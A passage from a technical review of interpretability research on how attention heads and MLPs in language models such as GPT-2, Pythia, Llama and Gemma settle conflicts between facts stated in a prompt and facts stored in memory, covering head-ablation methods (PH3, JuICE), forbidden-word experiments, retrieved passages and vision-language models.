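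They take this as evidence that prompts on different subjects activate different heads. Leaked answers could produce much the same pattern, because the boost works best where the product's name contains the answer. Campregher and colleagues measured the heads in each category, and their results make leakage the more likely explanation for GPT-2 small. The six main heads vary in strength between categories, but each head favours the same answer, true or false, in every category examined. L10H7 and L11H10 always favour the true answer, so they suppress the false answer even where the model still ranks it above the true one.

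Campregher and colleagues also tested whether these differences in strength come from the subject or the answer by comparing groups of 124 prompts that differed in only one of the two. The type of answer mattered far more. This is consistent with copy suppression, because the heads raise or lower the answer's score, so the type of answer should affect them more than the subject does.

Pythia-6.9B is more varied, with some heads that have a large effect on one type of answer and almost none on another. L16H17 promotes the false answer only when the answers are organisations, and L19H31 only when they are not. L18H10 and L24H5 promote the false answer for some types and the true answer for others. L24H5, for example, promotes the false answer when the answers are places and the true one when they are languages, and it has little effect on organisations.

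A search for the largest averages over the whole dataset would miss such heads. L24H5, for example, has an average counterfactual margin of just 0.03, but its margin has a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. A margin of that size, in either direction, changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about two.

The weights of these heads partly match their behaviour. Campregher and colleagues applied the decomposition that Yu and colleagues had used on the memory head for capitals. L20H18, the Pythia head that most favours the fact, is active for places and languages, and its directions contain words about both. The words for L24H5 are nearly all about English-speaking Commonwealth countries. L21H7 is active for organisations, but its words are about food, clothing and hobbies, so the match isn't reliable.

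Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow. Comparing GPT-2 small with Pythia-6.9B can't establish this, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data. The researchers acknowledge that testing it would require several sizes from one model family.

### Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B is close in size to Pythia-6.9B and also has 32 layers, so Dotsinski and colleagues expected similar results. They ran the experiment on it with 13,120 prompts selected the same way as before. Without any intervention, the model gave the true answer to 15% of them.

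The logit lens showed almost nothing about either answer in the first 15 layers, then a slow rise until layer 20. The margins of the attention blocks and MLPs stayed close to zero until about layer 23. The last layer supplied about half of the final logit of both answers, which Dotsinski and colleagues found even harder to explain than the lack of signal in the early layers. This jump may affect the choice between the answers less than its size suggests, because raising both logits equally doesn't change the difference between them.

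Among the individual heads, only L27H20 stood out, and it favours the false answer. The contributions in favour of the fact were small and spread over many heads, the largest being L28H15 and L31H14. Dotsinski and colleagues tried switching off L27H20 and tried boosting the other two with α = 5. Each intervention raised factual answers only slightly, from 15% to at most 22%. They suggest that Llama may spread the work over more heads, or that it may have specialised heads that the logit lens fails to detect.

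Dotsinski and colleagues cite Belrose and colleagues for the view that the logit lens is unreliable in larger models, but it also fails on the small OPT-125M, which suggests that a model's family matters more than its size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a comparable difference between families in the last layer. In a Qwen model, the raw lens scored 0.002 on geography at layer 27, while a tuned lens scored 0.576. In Gemma, the tuned lens improved the middle layers but not the last one, which suggests that Gemma's last layer represents things differently. Llama's jump in the last layer could reflect a failure of the raw lens, as in Qwen, or a real difference in representation, as the Gemma results suggest.

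The lack of a visible effect in the early layers is also poor evidence that nothing happens there. Gupta and colleagues found that the raw lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers mostly fall outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside those 1,000, so the result would look the same if the lens could not decode those layers at all. In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, *AttnComp* (2025) found middle-layer heads that give noticeably more attention to the passages relevant to a question.

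Even a better lens might miss the heads that matter, because the margin excludes the effects a head has through later heads. Suppose a head in layer 14 marks "Google" as the word to copy, and L27H20 then copies it. The layer 14 head would have a margin near zero under any lens, even if removing it stopped the copying.

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models spread copying across many heads. Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed a model's heads one by one, starting with those that copied least, and its ability to copy fell almost linearly from the first removals. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites this result and interprets it to mean that nearly all heads contribute to copying.

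Measurements of where heads attend suggest a much smaller group. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) scored the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B Instruct by how much they attend to the relevant part of a long prompt. Only two scored above 0.2, and 37 scored above 0.1. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja et al.) used a different attribution method and also found specialised heads, some that retrieve information from the prompt and others that store knowledge about entities.

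*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found copying heads in Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the model in the rerun, and tested them by replacing their outputs with averages. It distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy a word's meaning, as translation requires. Either kind could produce "Google" at the end of the iPhone prompt, so the model could still produce it with one head disabled. In Pythia, the two kinds seem to be partly fused, possibly because it was trained on far less text than the Llama models. This fusion might be one reason the same method worked better in Pythia.

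It seems more likely that the search missed important heads than that Llama has no specialised ones. However, none of these studies looked for heads that suppress a false answer, and a model can have specialised copying heads without having a counterpart to L10H7. The work may also be concentrated in a few dozen of the model's 1,024 heads, in which case intervening on one or two of them would change little. Later heads may also compensate for the loss of L27H20, as they do for the loss of name movers in GPT-2 small.

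The location of the intervention could matter too. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) added a vector to the internal states of three newer models, of about 1 to 2 billion parameters, to switch them between copying and recall. The vector easily made a model copy when added at the subject, the false answer or the last position, but it made a model recall only when added at the false answer. Dotsinski and colleagues changed what Llama's heads passed to the last position, and the model may already have selected "Google" by that point.

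## Heads that favour the context in one prompt and memory in another

When Dotsinski and colleagues altered one or two heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of factual answers rose by at most seven points. Removing dozens of heads at once can change far more answers. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) removed heads this way in eight models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and could push most answers about capitals towards either memory or the prompt. They concluded that the later layers contain two opposed groups, memory heads and context heads. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tried the same method on longer, more persuasive prompts. They found that some heads favour the context in one kind of prompt and memory in another.

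### Removing a group of heads

Jin and colleagues used prompts like those of Yu and colleagues ("The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:") and kept only the countries whose capital the model had stored. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked attention as Geva and colleagues had, and found that information about the question reached the last position earlier than the answer did. In later layers, when the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less probable. So the model seems to retrieve the stored answer partly from the subject of the sentence that contradicts it.

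An answer that agrees with memory doesn't always come from memory. When the prompt stated first that the capital of France was Paris and then that it was Rome, GPT-2 XL answered "Paris" 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention indicated that the model had copied the word from the prompt.

To find out which heads matter, Jin and colleagues developed a method called PH3, which scores each head in three runs:

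1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a prompt where a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "Rome", and store the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more. Hold every head at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

The score is the amount by which the swap reduces the lead of "Rome" over "Paris":

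score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] before the swap − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] after the swap

A head with a positive score helps the prompt's answer, and a head with a negative score hinders it. To make the model follow the prompt, Jin and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative scores by setting their outputs to zero. To make it answer from memory, they scored the heads again with the placeholder in place of "France" and removed those that most hindered "Paris". Removing about 5% of the heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

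Averaged over the eight models, the share of answers from memory rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, whereas Yu and colleagues gained seven percentage points by boosting the single memory head of Pythia-1.4B. In the other direction, the share of answers from the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. Written instructions were much less reliable. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to ignore the context and use its internal memory, answers from memory fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. GPT-2 XL is a base model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, which makes this drop less surprising.

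Jin and colleagues scored the heads only on capitals, then removed the same heads in prompts about official languages, the countries of cities and the continents of countries. They called the heads universal because the answers usually shifted in the intended direction, but the results in their tables are uneven. In OPT-1.3B, removing heads to promote the prompt's answer about continents instead cut that answer's share from 80.8% to 44.1%, and over half of the outputs were neither the prompt's answer nor the remembered one. In LLaMA2-13B, removing heads to promote the remembered answer raised the share of correct continents only from 5.6% to 11.9%, and 43% of the outputs were neither answer.

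They also reported that removing heads gained 4.8 points on questions with retrieved passages, or 6.2 points when combined with an added instruction. They acknowledge that they didn't test how removing heads affects the model's other abilities.

### Six kinds of fact and three conditions

Jin and colleagues tested mostly substitution conflicts. Li and colleagues built a wider collection, which later work calls ParaConflict. It covers six kinds of fact: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, companies' founders, companies' headquarters, athletes' sports and books' authors. The first three have around 200 examples each and the others around 500. Every fact appears in three conditions:

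- No conflict: "LeBron James plays the sport of".
- Substitution conflict: the same words after the sentence "LeBron James plays the sport of tennis."
- Coherent conflict: a fluent passage about LeBron James's brilliant career in tennis, then the question of which sport he plays and the opening words of the answer.

Gemma-2b, a 2024 model from Google, gave the true answer in 78.1% of prompts without a conflict, 11.3% of those with a substitution conflict and 0.2% of those with a coherent one. In the 2026 rerun, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of conflict can be much larger in newer models than in old ones. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave the prompt's answer in 39% of substitution conflicts and 97% of coherent ones. For GPT-2 small the figures were 90% and 92%, though the first was already too high to allow a large gap.

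The two conditions differ in more than coherence. The passage about LeBron James mentions tennis four times, and the coherent prompts include a question that the substitution prompts lack. Repetition and wording each had large effects in the rerun by Fouilhé and colleagues, so they could explain part of the difference between the conditions.

### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues first tested whole layers of Gemma-2b on capitals that the model knew. They removed the attention block, the MLP or both from one layer at a time and measured the probability of the true capital. Without a conflict, nearly every removal lowered it. In coherent conflicts nearly every removal raised it, and in substitution conflicts the results were mixed. Across the model's 26 layers, by the paper's count, removing any one of six attention blocks or a single MLP raised the probability in all three conditions.

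Part of this pattern may only reflect the starting values, as in Huang's arithmetic and copying tests. In a coherent conflict, the true capital starts at about 0.03, so damage can hardly lower it. Without a conflict, it starts high, so damage can hardly raise it.

The results for single heads are harder to dismiss in this way. Li and colleagues ranked the heads of Gemma-2b by how much removing each one changed the probability of the false capital in substitution conflicts. They then removed the top four, one at a time, in coherent conflicts.

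| Head removed | False capital, substitution conflict | False capital, coherent conflict | True capital, coherent conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads, L9H3 and L13H5, reversed their effect between substitution and coherent conflicts. Li and colleagues describe this as half of the strongest context heads turning into memory heads. The definition used by Jin and colleagues would swap these labels, because removing these heads from substitution prompts made the false capital more probable. By that definition, they would be memory heads in substitution conflicts, and L9H3 and L13H5 would turn into context heads in coherent ones.

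A low starting probability can't explain it, since removing L8H0 or L15H6 from the same coherent prompts still made the false capital more probable. But the result covers four heads in one model and one kind of fact, and the table gives only averages.

Li and colleagues call this phenomenon a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that one influential head can contribute to both answers and its input determines which answer gains more. This finding goes further than the differences Campregher and colleagues found between types of answer in Pythia-6.9B, because in Gemma-2b the facts stayed the same and only the text around them changed.

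A head can switch between favouring the context and favouring memory without changing what it does, as L10H7 in GPT-2 small does when the prompt states the true answer. L9H3 might likewise perform the same operation in both conditions but attend to a different word in the longer prompt. Li and colleagues don't report where the four heads attend, so this remains open. Removing a head also changes the input to later heads, so the reversal may arise partly in those later heads.

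*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust such labels, which is that removing a head can show that it matters in one prompt without showing what it would do in another. Quirke studied tasks such as clock arithmetic in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in a Qwen model seemed to carry the operation "add", because ablating it did damage and restoring its original output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of that damage. Quirke then copied the output of the selected heads from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control that involved no change of operation raised it by 1.34. The heads had carried over something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

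### Ten removals that achieve less than three

PH3 scores each head with all other heads held fixed, but then removes dozens of heads at once, which allows the outputs of the remaining heads to change. Li and colleagues tested whether the effects of removing individual heads add up. Using a small part of the capitals data, they looked for the heads whose individual removal most raised the probability of the true capital in coherent conflicts. They then removed the heads with the largest effects together in the remaining prompts.

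| Heads removed | Probability of the true capital |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

Removing any one of the ten heads helps, but removing all ten helps less than removing three. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because removing an early head changes the residual stream that later heads take as input. A later head that was copying the false capital may then do something else, and removing it too may remove something useful. Self-repair is a known example of this kind of change.

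The drop could also have happened because removing ten heads raised the score of some third word. That would lower the probability of the true capital even if each head's effect on the logits simply added to the others. This is plausible because many outputs in the tables of Jin and colleagues were neither answer. The reported results include only the probability of the true capital, so they can't separate the two explanations.

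### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to work around this problem. It first searches for heads whose effect doesn't depend on the kind of prompt.

1. Take four example facts, each in all three conditions.
2. Strengthen or weaken one head at a time by several amounts, and record how the probability of the wanted answer changes.
3. Discard any head whose total effect is harmful in any of the three conditions.
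4. From the rest, keep the five or ten best heads to strengthen and the five or ten best to weaken.

To answer a new prompt, the model processes it twice. The first run is normal, except that the program stores the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, it adds a multiple of each stored output to what the same head now produces:

new output = output in the second run + β × output stored in the first run

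The multiplier β is positive for heads that the method strengthens and negative for heads that it weakens. Li and colleagues choose the values of β using separate validation data.

Ordinary scaling multiplies a head's output in the run being altered, while JuICE uses the head's output from the unaltered model. If an early and a late head are scaled in the same run, changing the early head alters the late head's output before that output is scaled. The late head may by then be writing the true answer, in which case weakening it would be a mistake. JuICE instead subtracts what the late head wrote in the unaltered model, where the search also measured each head. The outputs of later heads can still change in the second run, but this no longer affects the correction.

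The next table shows average accuracy on Gemma-2b over the six kinds of fact. PH3 appears twice, once with 200 examples for choosing heads, as Jin and colleagues intended, and once with the four that JuICE uses. The single-run version of JuICE chooses its heads the same way as the full version but scales them in one pass.

| Method | No conflict | Substitution conflict | Coherent conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
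| Unaltered model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| PH3, 200 examples | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| PH3, 4 examples | 63.5% | 25.7% | 0.1% |
| JuICE in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

With JuICE, Gemma-2b answered nearly as well after a misleading passage as with no passage. JuICE's second run accounts for 16 points of the gain in substitution conflicts and 21 in coherent ones. PH3 also made recall worse when the prompt didn't contradict the model's memory. With 200 examples, the share of book authors named correctly fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, even though the heads had been found by a search on capitals.

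In substitution conflicts, however, JuICE had less of an advantage over PH3 in other models than in Gemma-2b. In LLaMA2-7B, PH3 with 200 examples reached 82.0% and JuICE 82.5%, and in OLMo-7B PH3 was slightly ahead. The differences were larger in coherent conflicts, where PH3 reached 54.5% in LLaMA2-7B and JuICE 83.0%.

In LLaMA2-7B, heads that PH3 chose on capitals raised the share of correct company headquarters from 1.1% to 74.0% in substitution conflicts, but the same method reached only 12.1% in coherent conflicts. For this model, then, the passage around the false answer mattered far more than the switch from countries to companies. Li and colleagues, by contrast, argue that PH3's heads transfer only between closely related subjects, such as capitals and languages.

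JuICE can also make a model rely more on the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this on five tasks where the model should follow the prompt against its habits, such as ending the proverb "Better late than" with the word "early". JuICE raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for PH3 with 200 examples. The largest gain, 48 points, was on the proverb-ending task, which had supplied the examples for choosing heads. On questions about passages with substituted answers, JuICE raised StableLM 2's accuracy only from 10.4% to 13.0%, while a method that adjusts the output probabilities instead of the heads reached 37.0%.

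JuICE was less effective when the prompts were reworded, but it still worked. In substitution conflicts with randomly chosen wordings, Gemma-2b's accuracy was 64.5% with JuICE and 2.3% without it. As with the Redefine intervention, someone has to decide in advance which source to trust.

JuICE's success also shows that some heads have a fairly stable effect, which qualifies the claim about superposition. Its search keeps only heads that help in all three conditions, and it finds enough of them to control the answer. Heads chosen using only prompts about capitals also work for athletes, authors and companies. Other heads, such as L9H3, reverse their effect from one kind of prompt to another, which is a reason to test a head on several kinds before naming it.

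### One head that learns both tasks

To show how a single head could come to serve both memory and context, Li and colleagues analysed a transformer small enough to solve on paper. It has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs, and it learns two tasks whose prompts end in the same trigger word. In the recall task, the prompt contains a subject and the model must give the stored answer for it. In the copying task, the trigger has already appeared earlier in the prompt, and the model must repeat the word that followed it there.

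The iPhone prompt can illustrate the set-up, with "by" as the trigger. The first head is the earlier half of the induction mechanism and marks "Google" as the word after "by". The second head reads from the last position and has to do everything else. Four constants describe what it has learned:

- C1 is how strongly the head attends to the word that followed the earlier trigger ("Google").
- C2 is how strongly it attends to the subject ("iPhone").
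- C3 is how strongly it writes the word it has read, which is copying.
- C4 is how strongly it writes the stored answer when it has read a subject ("Apple"), which is recall.

C1 and C2 are attention scores and pass through the softmax. In a text of T words, where the remaining T − 2 positions have scores near zero, the two logits are

logit of Google = C3 · exp(C1) / Z

logit of Apple = C4 · exp(C2) / Z

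with Z = exp(C1) + exp(C2) + T − 2. Both have the same denominator, so the fact wins when

exp(C1) · C3 < exp(C2) · C4.

If C1 = 2, C3 = 1, C2 = 1.5 and C4 = 2, the copying side comes to 7.4 and the recall side to 9.0, so the model answers "Apple". If C1 rises to 2.3, the copying side becomes 10.0 and the model answers "Google". The head still stores the same information about the iPhone, but slightly stronger attention on the copying side reversed the answer. Li and colleagues add that the constants should vary with the fact in real models. If frequent facts have a larger C2 or C4, that would match the frequency effect that Yu and colleagues found.

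The small model also shows why removing heads can backfire. With C1 = 2.3 and a text of ten words, the formulas give these logits:

| Intervention | Logit of Apple | Logit of Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.399 | 0.444 |
| Remove both heads in one run | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first head only | 0.665 | 0.074 |
| Run twice, subtracting both stored outputs | 0.266 | −0.370 |

Both heads count as context heads here, because removing either one ends Google's lead. Removing both leaves the model no better than chance. If only the first head is removed, the second can no longer find the word that followed "by", so it attends mostly to "iPhone" and recalls "Apple". JuICE keeps the second head's new output and subtracts only its old one, so "Apple" wins. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cases where copying strongly dominates. The third row shows the limit of their proof, because removing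 just the first head would have worked as well, in a single run. Running the model twice beats removing every suspected context head, but it may not beat removing a better choice of heads.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Gemma-2b. The most important simplification is that the second layer has only one head. Both tasks depend on that layer, so they have to share the head, whereas a real model has hundreds of heads and could use different ones for each task. The simplified model also has no MLPs, so the attention head has to store the facts, although evidence from GPT-style models indicates that MLPs store much of that knowledge.

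The account of training is even more idealised. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces the shared head, but they assume that the first head already works perfectly, replace softmax attention with a linear version, make all word vectors perpendicular and show the model each fact once. Real training text often contains both a known subject and something to copy, but their model never trains on such text, so it cannot learn which to favour. In the conflict task, the copied word is an arbitrary filler word, not a rival answer. Their work shows that one head can hold both abilities and that ordinary training can put them there, but it includes nothing like the persuasive passage that reversed L9H3.

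### How many heads do real models share between answers?

Evidence from larger models suggests that influential heads often support both competing answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studied conflicts between two stored facts. The researchers trained four models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, on biographies of invented people. Some of these people had two biographies that were identical except for the university they attended. For each person, the researchers picked the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer, then dropped those that contributed strongly to both. On average, only 7 to 14 heads remained, depending on the model, and 5 to 11 remained for conflicts about real-world facts.

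The overlap may be less meaningful than it looks, because a head that raises the scores of all university names would contribute to both answers without favouring either. Still, the distinction was useful when Pham and colleagues used JuICE to strengthen the heads for the answer that the model hadn't given. For real-world facts, this switched Llama-3.2-1B's answer in 57.3% of cases with all 30 heads and in 73.2% with only the specialised ones. The improvement in Qwen3-4B was smaller, from 48.3% to 55.5%, and GPT-2 XL stayed at 77.7%.

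Pham and colleagues chose these heads separately for each prompt. They also looked for heads that recurred in at least half of the prompts. When they replaced the outputs of those recurring heads with outputs from a model that had learned only one answer, the answer switched in at most 29% of the real-world cases. They take this as evidence against a single circuit that handles every conflict, though they note that their search was coarse.

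A search for whole sets of heads gives stronger evidence of sharing. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, worked with Llama 3.1 8B and prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, but it makes "Tokyo" a more likely next word, an effect that *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls contextual entrainment. Zheng and Shi gave every head an on-off switch and trained all the switches together to restore the lead of the right answer, "Beijing". They did this for 19 kinds of relation, both separately and mixed together.

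Removing the 80 heads, out of 1,024, that the mixed search ranked highest restored 1.46 times the lead that the distracting sentence had taken away. Sets found for a single relation restored 1.40 times the lost lead on that relation. Each of these sets worked best on its own relation, and somewhat better on related ones than on unrelated ones. But the separate searches found many of the same heads, and heads they rarely found had almost no effect.

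The number of heads mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from the experiment on Gemma-2b. The top 20 heads of the mixed search restored only 0.21 of the lost lead and the top 40 restored 0.72, so doubling the number of heads more than tripled the effect. This is probably because Zheng and Shi trained the switches together, which favours heads that work well in combination, while Li and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects. It would also explain why Dotsinski and colleagues achieved so little by changing one or two heads of the same model. However, Zheng and Shi's prompts don't contradict any stored fact, so the shared heads they found are candidates for copying in general. It is untested whether these heads would keep their role after a false statement about China itself.

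## When the context weakens recall itself: forbidden words, retrieved passages and images

A prompt can stop a model from answering "Apple" by acting at either of two stages. In outvoting, the model recalls "Apple" as usual, but components at the last position lower its logit or raise a rival's logit more. The suppression of copied words in GPT-2 small also happens at this late stage, though it lowers the logit of "Google" instead. In prevention, the prompt interferes earlier, at the word "iPhone", so the MLPs there add less information about Apple and later heads have little to extract.

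Preventing recall and overriding a recalled fact can produce the same final probabilities. Experiments that change only the last position can't rule out prevention, because a fact the model never recalled is missing there too. To detect prevention, an experiment has to change something at the subject's position and check whether recall comes back.

### Forbidding the right answer

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied Mary and John, told Llama 2's chat models to complete factual statements truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", one prompt forbids "California" and the other forbids "Florida". The prompts are otherwise identical, so comparing them separates the effect of forbidding the right answer from the effect of having a ban at all.

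In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average is this large partly because the researchers kept only facts where the ban cut the odds at least 100-fold.

The residual stream at the last position is a sum of 1,057 terms in this model: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. To score a component, Wang and colleagues took the sum from the "Florida" prompt and replaced that component's term with its term from the "California" prompt:

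score = log-odds of the right answer after the swap − log-odds before the swap

They averaged this over all pairs. A negative score means the component helps hold back the right answer. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Adding c to one token's logit adds exactly c to its log-odds (in natural logarithms), however likely the token was. The strongest component, head L18H9, cut the odds by a factor of about 2.3 on its own.

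They then swapped in more and more components together, starting with the strongest. The top 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs) reproduced the full suppression. The 13-billion-parameter model needed 36 and the 70-billion-parameter model 34, although both have more components in total. Swapping in further components pushed the suppression past its normal level, until those at the bottom of the ranking, which favour the right answer, brought it back down to normal.

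The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. Their OV circuits tended to lower the logit of whatever word the heads attended to. These heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer. L10H7 in GPT-2 small similarly attends to words that the model is about to predict.

Beyond this, the 35 components have little in common. Head L18H9 gave the forbidden word 57% of its attention, but L31H27, the twelfth most important component, gave it 0.04%. L19H13 attended to the word more than L31H27 did and had a more suppressive OV circuit, yet it ranked outside the top 35. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model relies on "messy heuristics" more than on any simple algorithm. They couldn't fully explain the attention pattern of even one head. They added that a more capable model might have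 a simpler mechanism, or that heads and MLPs may be the wrong units to divide the model into.

The model's replacement answers point to outvoting. For example, if its top candidates under a harmless ban are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", then when "Football" is forbidden it usually answers "Tennis", the first candidate that isn't a variant of the forbidden word. We would expect this if late heads push down one word and its variants and leave the rest of the ranking alone. A ban that disrupted recall at the subject should have disturbed the other candidates too.

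A negative score can mean either that a head extracts less "California" from "Golden Gate Bridge" or that it attends to the ban and suppresses "California". The attention patterns and OV circuits show that many of the top heads do the latter. It remains unclear which explanation applies to components such as L31H27, which barely attend to the forbidden word.

### When the forbidden word rises and then falls

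Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, repeated the test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,500 prompts about facts, idioms and other one-word answers. The ban often failed on this model, which used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher.

On these high-probability prompts, the logit lens gave the forbidden word a final probability of about 0.93 without the ban. With the ban, the probability was 0.22 when the model obeyed and 0.86 when it didn't. When the model obeyed, the probability rose until around layer 25 of 27 and then fell. This is outvoting, because the word had reached the last position before the model dropped it.

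Rana also replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the run without a ban. Replacing it after the final layer reproduces the unbanned prediction. In the prompts where the model had not produced the banned word, this raised the word's probability by 0.38 on average. Replacing it at layer 25 or earlier raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers therefore cancelled most of the change, presumably by using information about the ban from other positions in the prompt.

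At the final layer, attention wrote against the forbidden word and the MLP wrote in favour of it, whether or not the model obeyed:

| High-probability prompts | MLP contribution | Attention contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model obeyed the ban | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model used the forbidden word | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Most of the difference between the two rows comes from the MLP promoting the word less, not from attention suppressing it more. So even at this late stage, the ban seems to work partly by reducing support for the word.

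*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that forbidden concepts remain readable from the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B even when the model avoids mentioning them. This is partly because the ban names the concept, but the concept also remained readable when the prompt only described it. The finding is weak evidence for outvoting, since a concept can be readable without the model using it or recalling any fact about it.

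### Retrieved passages and unrelated sentences

Many systems retrieve documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) asked whether models still recall a fact when a retrieved passage states it. They applied causal tracing to Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, with and without a passage that stated the right answer once. In Llama-2, restoring the MLP output at the subject's last token had an average effect of 0.2 on the answer's probability without the passage, but only 0.0375 with it. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a reduced effect over more than 1,200 facts.

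The experiment shows that the models rely less on recall when given a passage, but it isn't evidence that the passage prevents recall or that copying outvotes it. In the runs with a passage, Wadhwa and colleagues added noise to the passage as well as to the subject, so restoring the subject left the copying route damaged. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject, the answer's probability fell by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer in the passage lowered it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. But blocking the subject would also have little effect if recall worked normally and copying was sufficient by itself, because the passage agrees with the stored fact and both routes lead to the same word.

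A sentence that offers no answer can also weaken the stored one. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, nearly as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich (2.6). Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which models given a passage, relevant or not, dropped a stored answer in over 60% of cases.

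Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B. After an irrelevant sentence, the MLPs at the subject still promoted words associated with it about as strongly as before, so recall there seemed intact. The loss arose partly in a small set of attention heads that shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. They then contributed less to "Berlin", mainly because their output drew less on the question, not because it suppressed "Berlin".

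In this third possibility, the model recalls the fact but extracts less of it. Stopping about ten such heads from reading the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The same thing may happen when the prompt contains a false answer, but we can't tell from these prompts how much it would matter compared with copying.

### Recall after a name and after a picture

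The clearest evidence of prevention comes from vision-language models, which turn an image into a series of vectors and process them alongside the text. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave these models a false statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked where the building is, either naming it or showing a picture of it. In the main experiment, the false statement was always text.

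The researchers kept only cases where the model recognised the picture and could recall the fact from both the name and the picture when the prompt didn't contradict it. This left between a little over 1,000 and about 2,600 of the nearly 38,000 pairs, depending on the model. The table shows how often each model gave the stored answer despite the false statement, first when the question used a name and then when it used a picture.

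| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% / 25% | 2% / 83% | 6% / 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% / 61% | 22% / 35% | 4% / 52% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49% / 77% | 89% / 99% | 26% / 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% / 13% | 4% / 3% | 13% / 7% |

The first three models resisted the false statement much more often when they saw a picture. Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference in these models with three interventions at the entity's tokens, meaning the words of the name or the patches of the picture. For the first two, they measured the model's preference as

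M = log P(stored answer) − log P(prompt's answer).

The researchers removed the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time. When the entity was shown as a picture, this moved the model's preference strongly towards the prompt's answer. The effect was largest in the early layers of Qwen and Gemma and around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. When the entity was given by name, the preference changed much less. So the MLPs that usually supply a fact did so for pictures but contributed little for names.

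**Blocking attention to the false statement.** The MLPs might always contribute less for names, or the false statement might be reducing their contribution. To find out, the researchers stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the statement in every layer from the first up to a chosen layer. This shifted the preference strongly towards the stored answer when the question used a name, but only slightly when it used a picture. For names, the shift in many cases peaked when the block extended to about the middle layers. The false statement therefore starts suppressing recall of named entities in the early layers, and attention to it beyond the middle layers adds little suppression.

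They then blocked attention to the false statement again, this time holding the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens to their values from the normal run. This removed most of the shift, so attention to the false statement affects the answer largely by changing those outputs.

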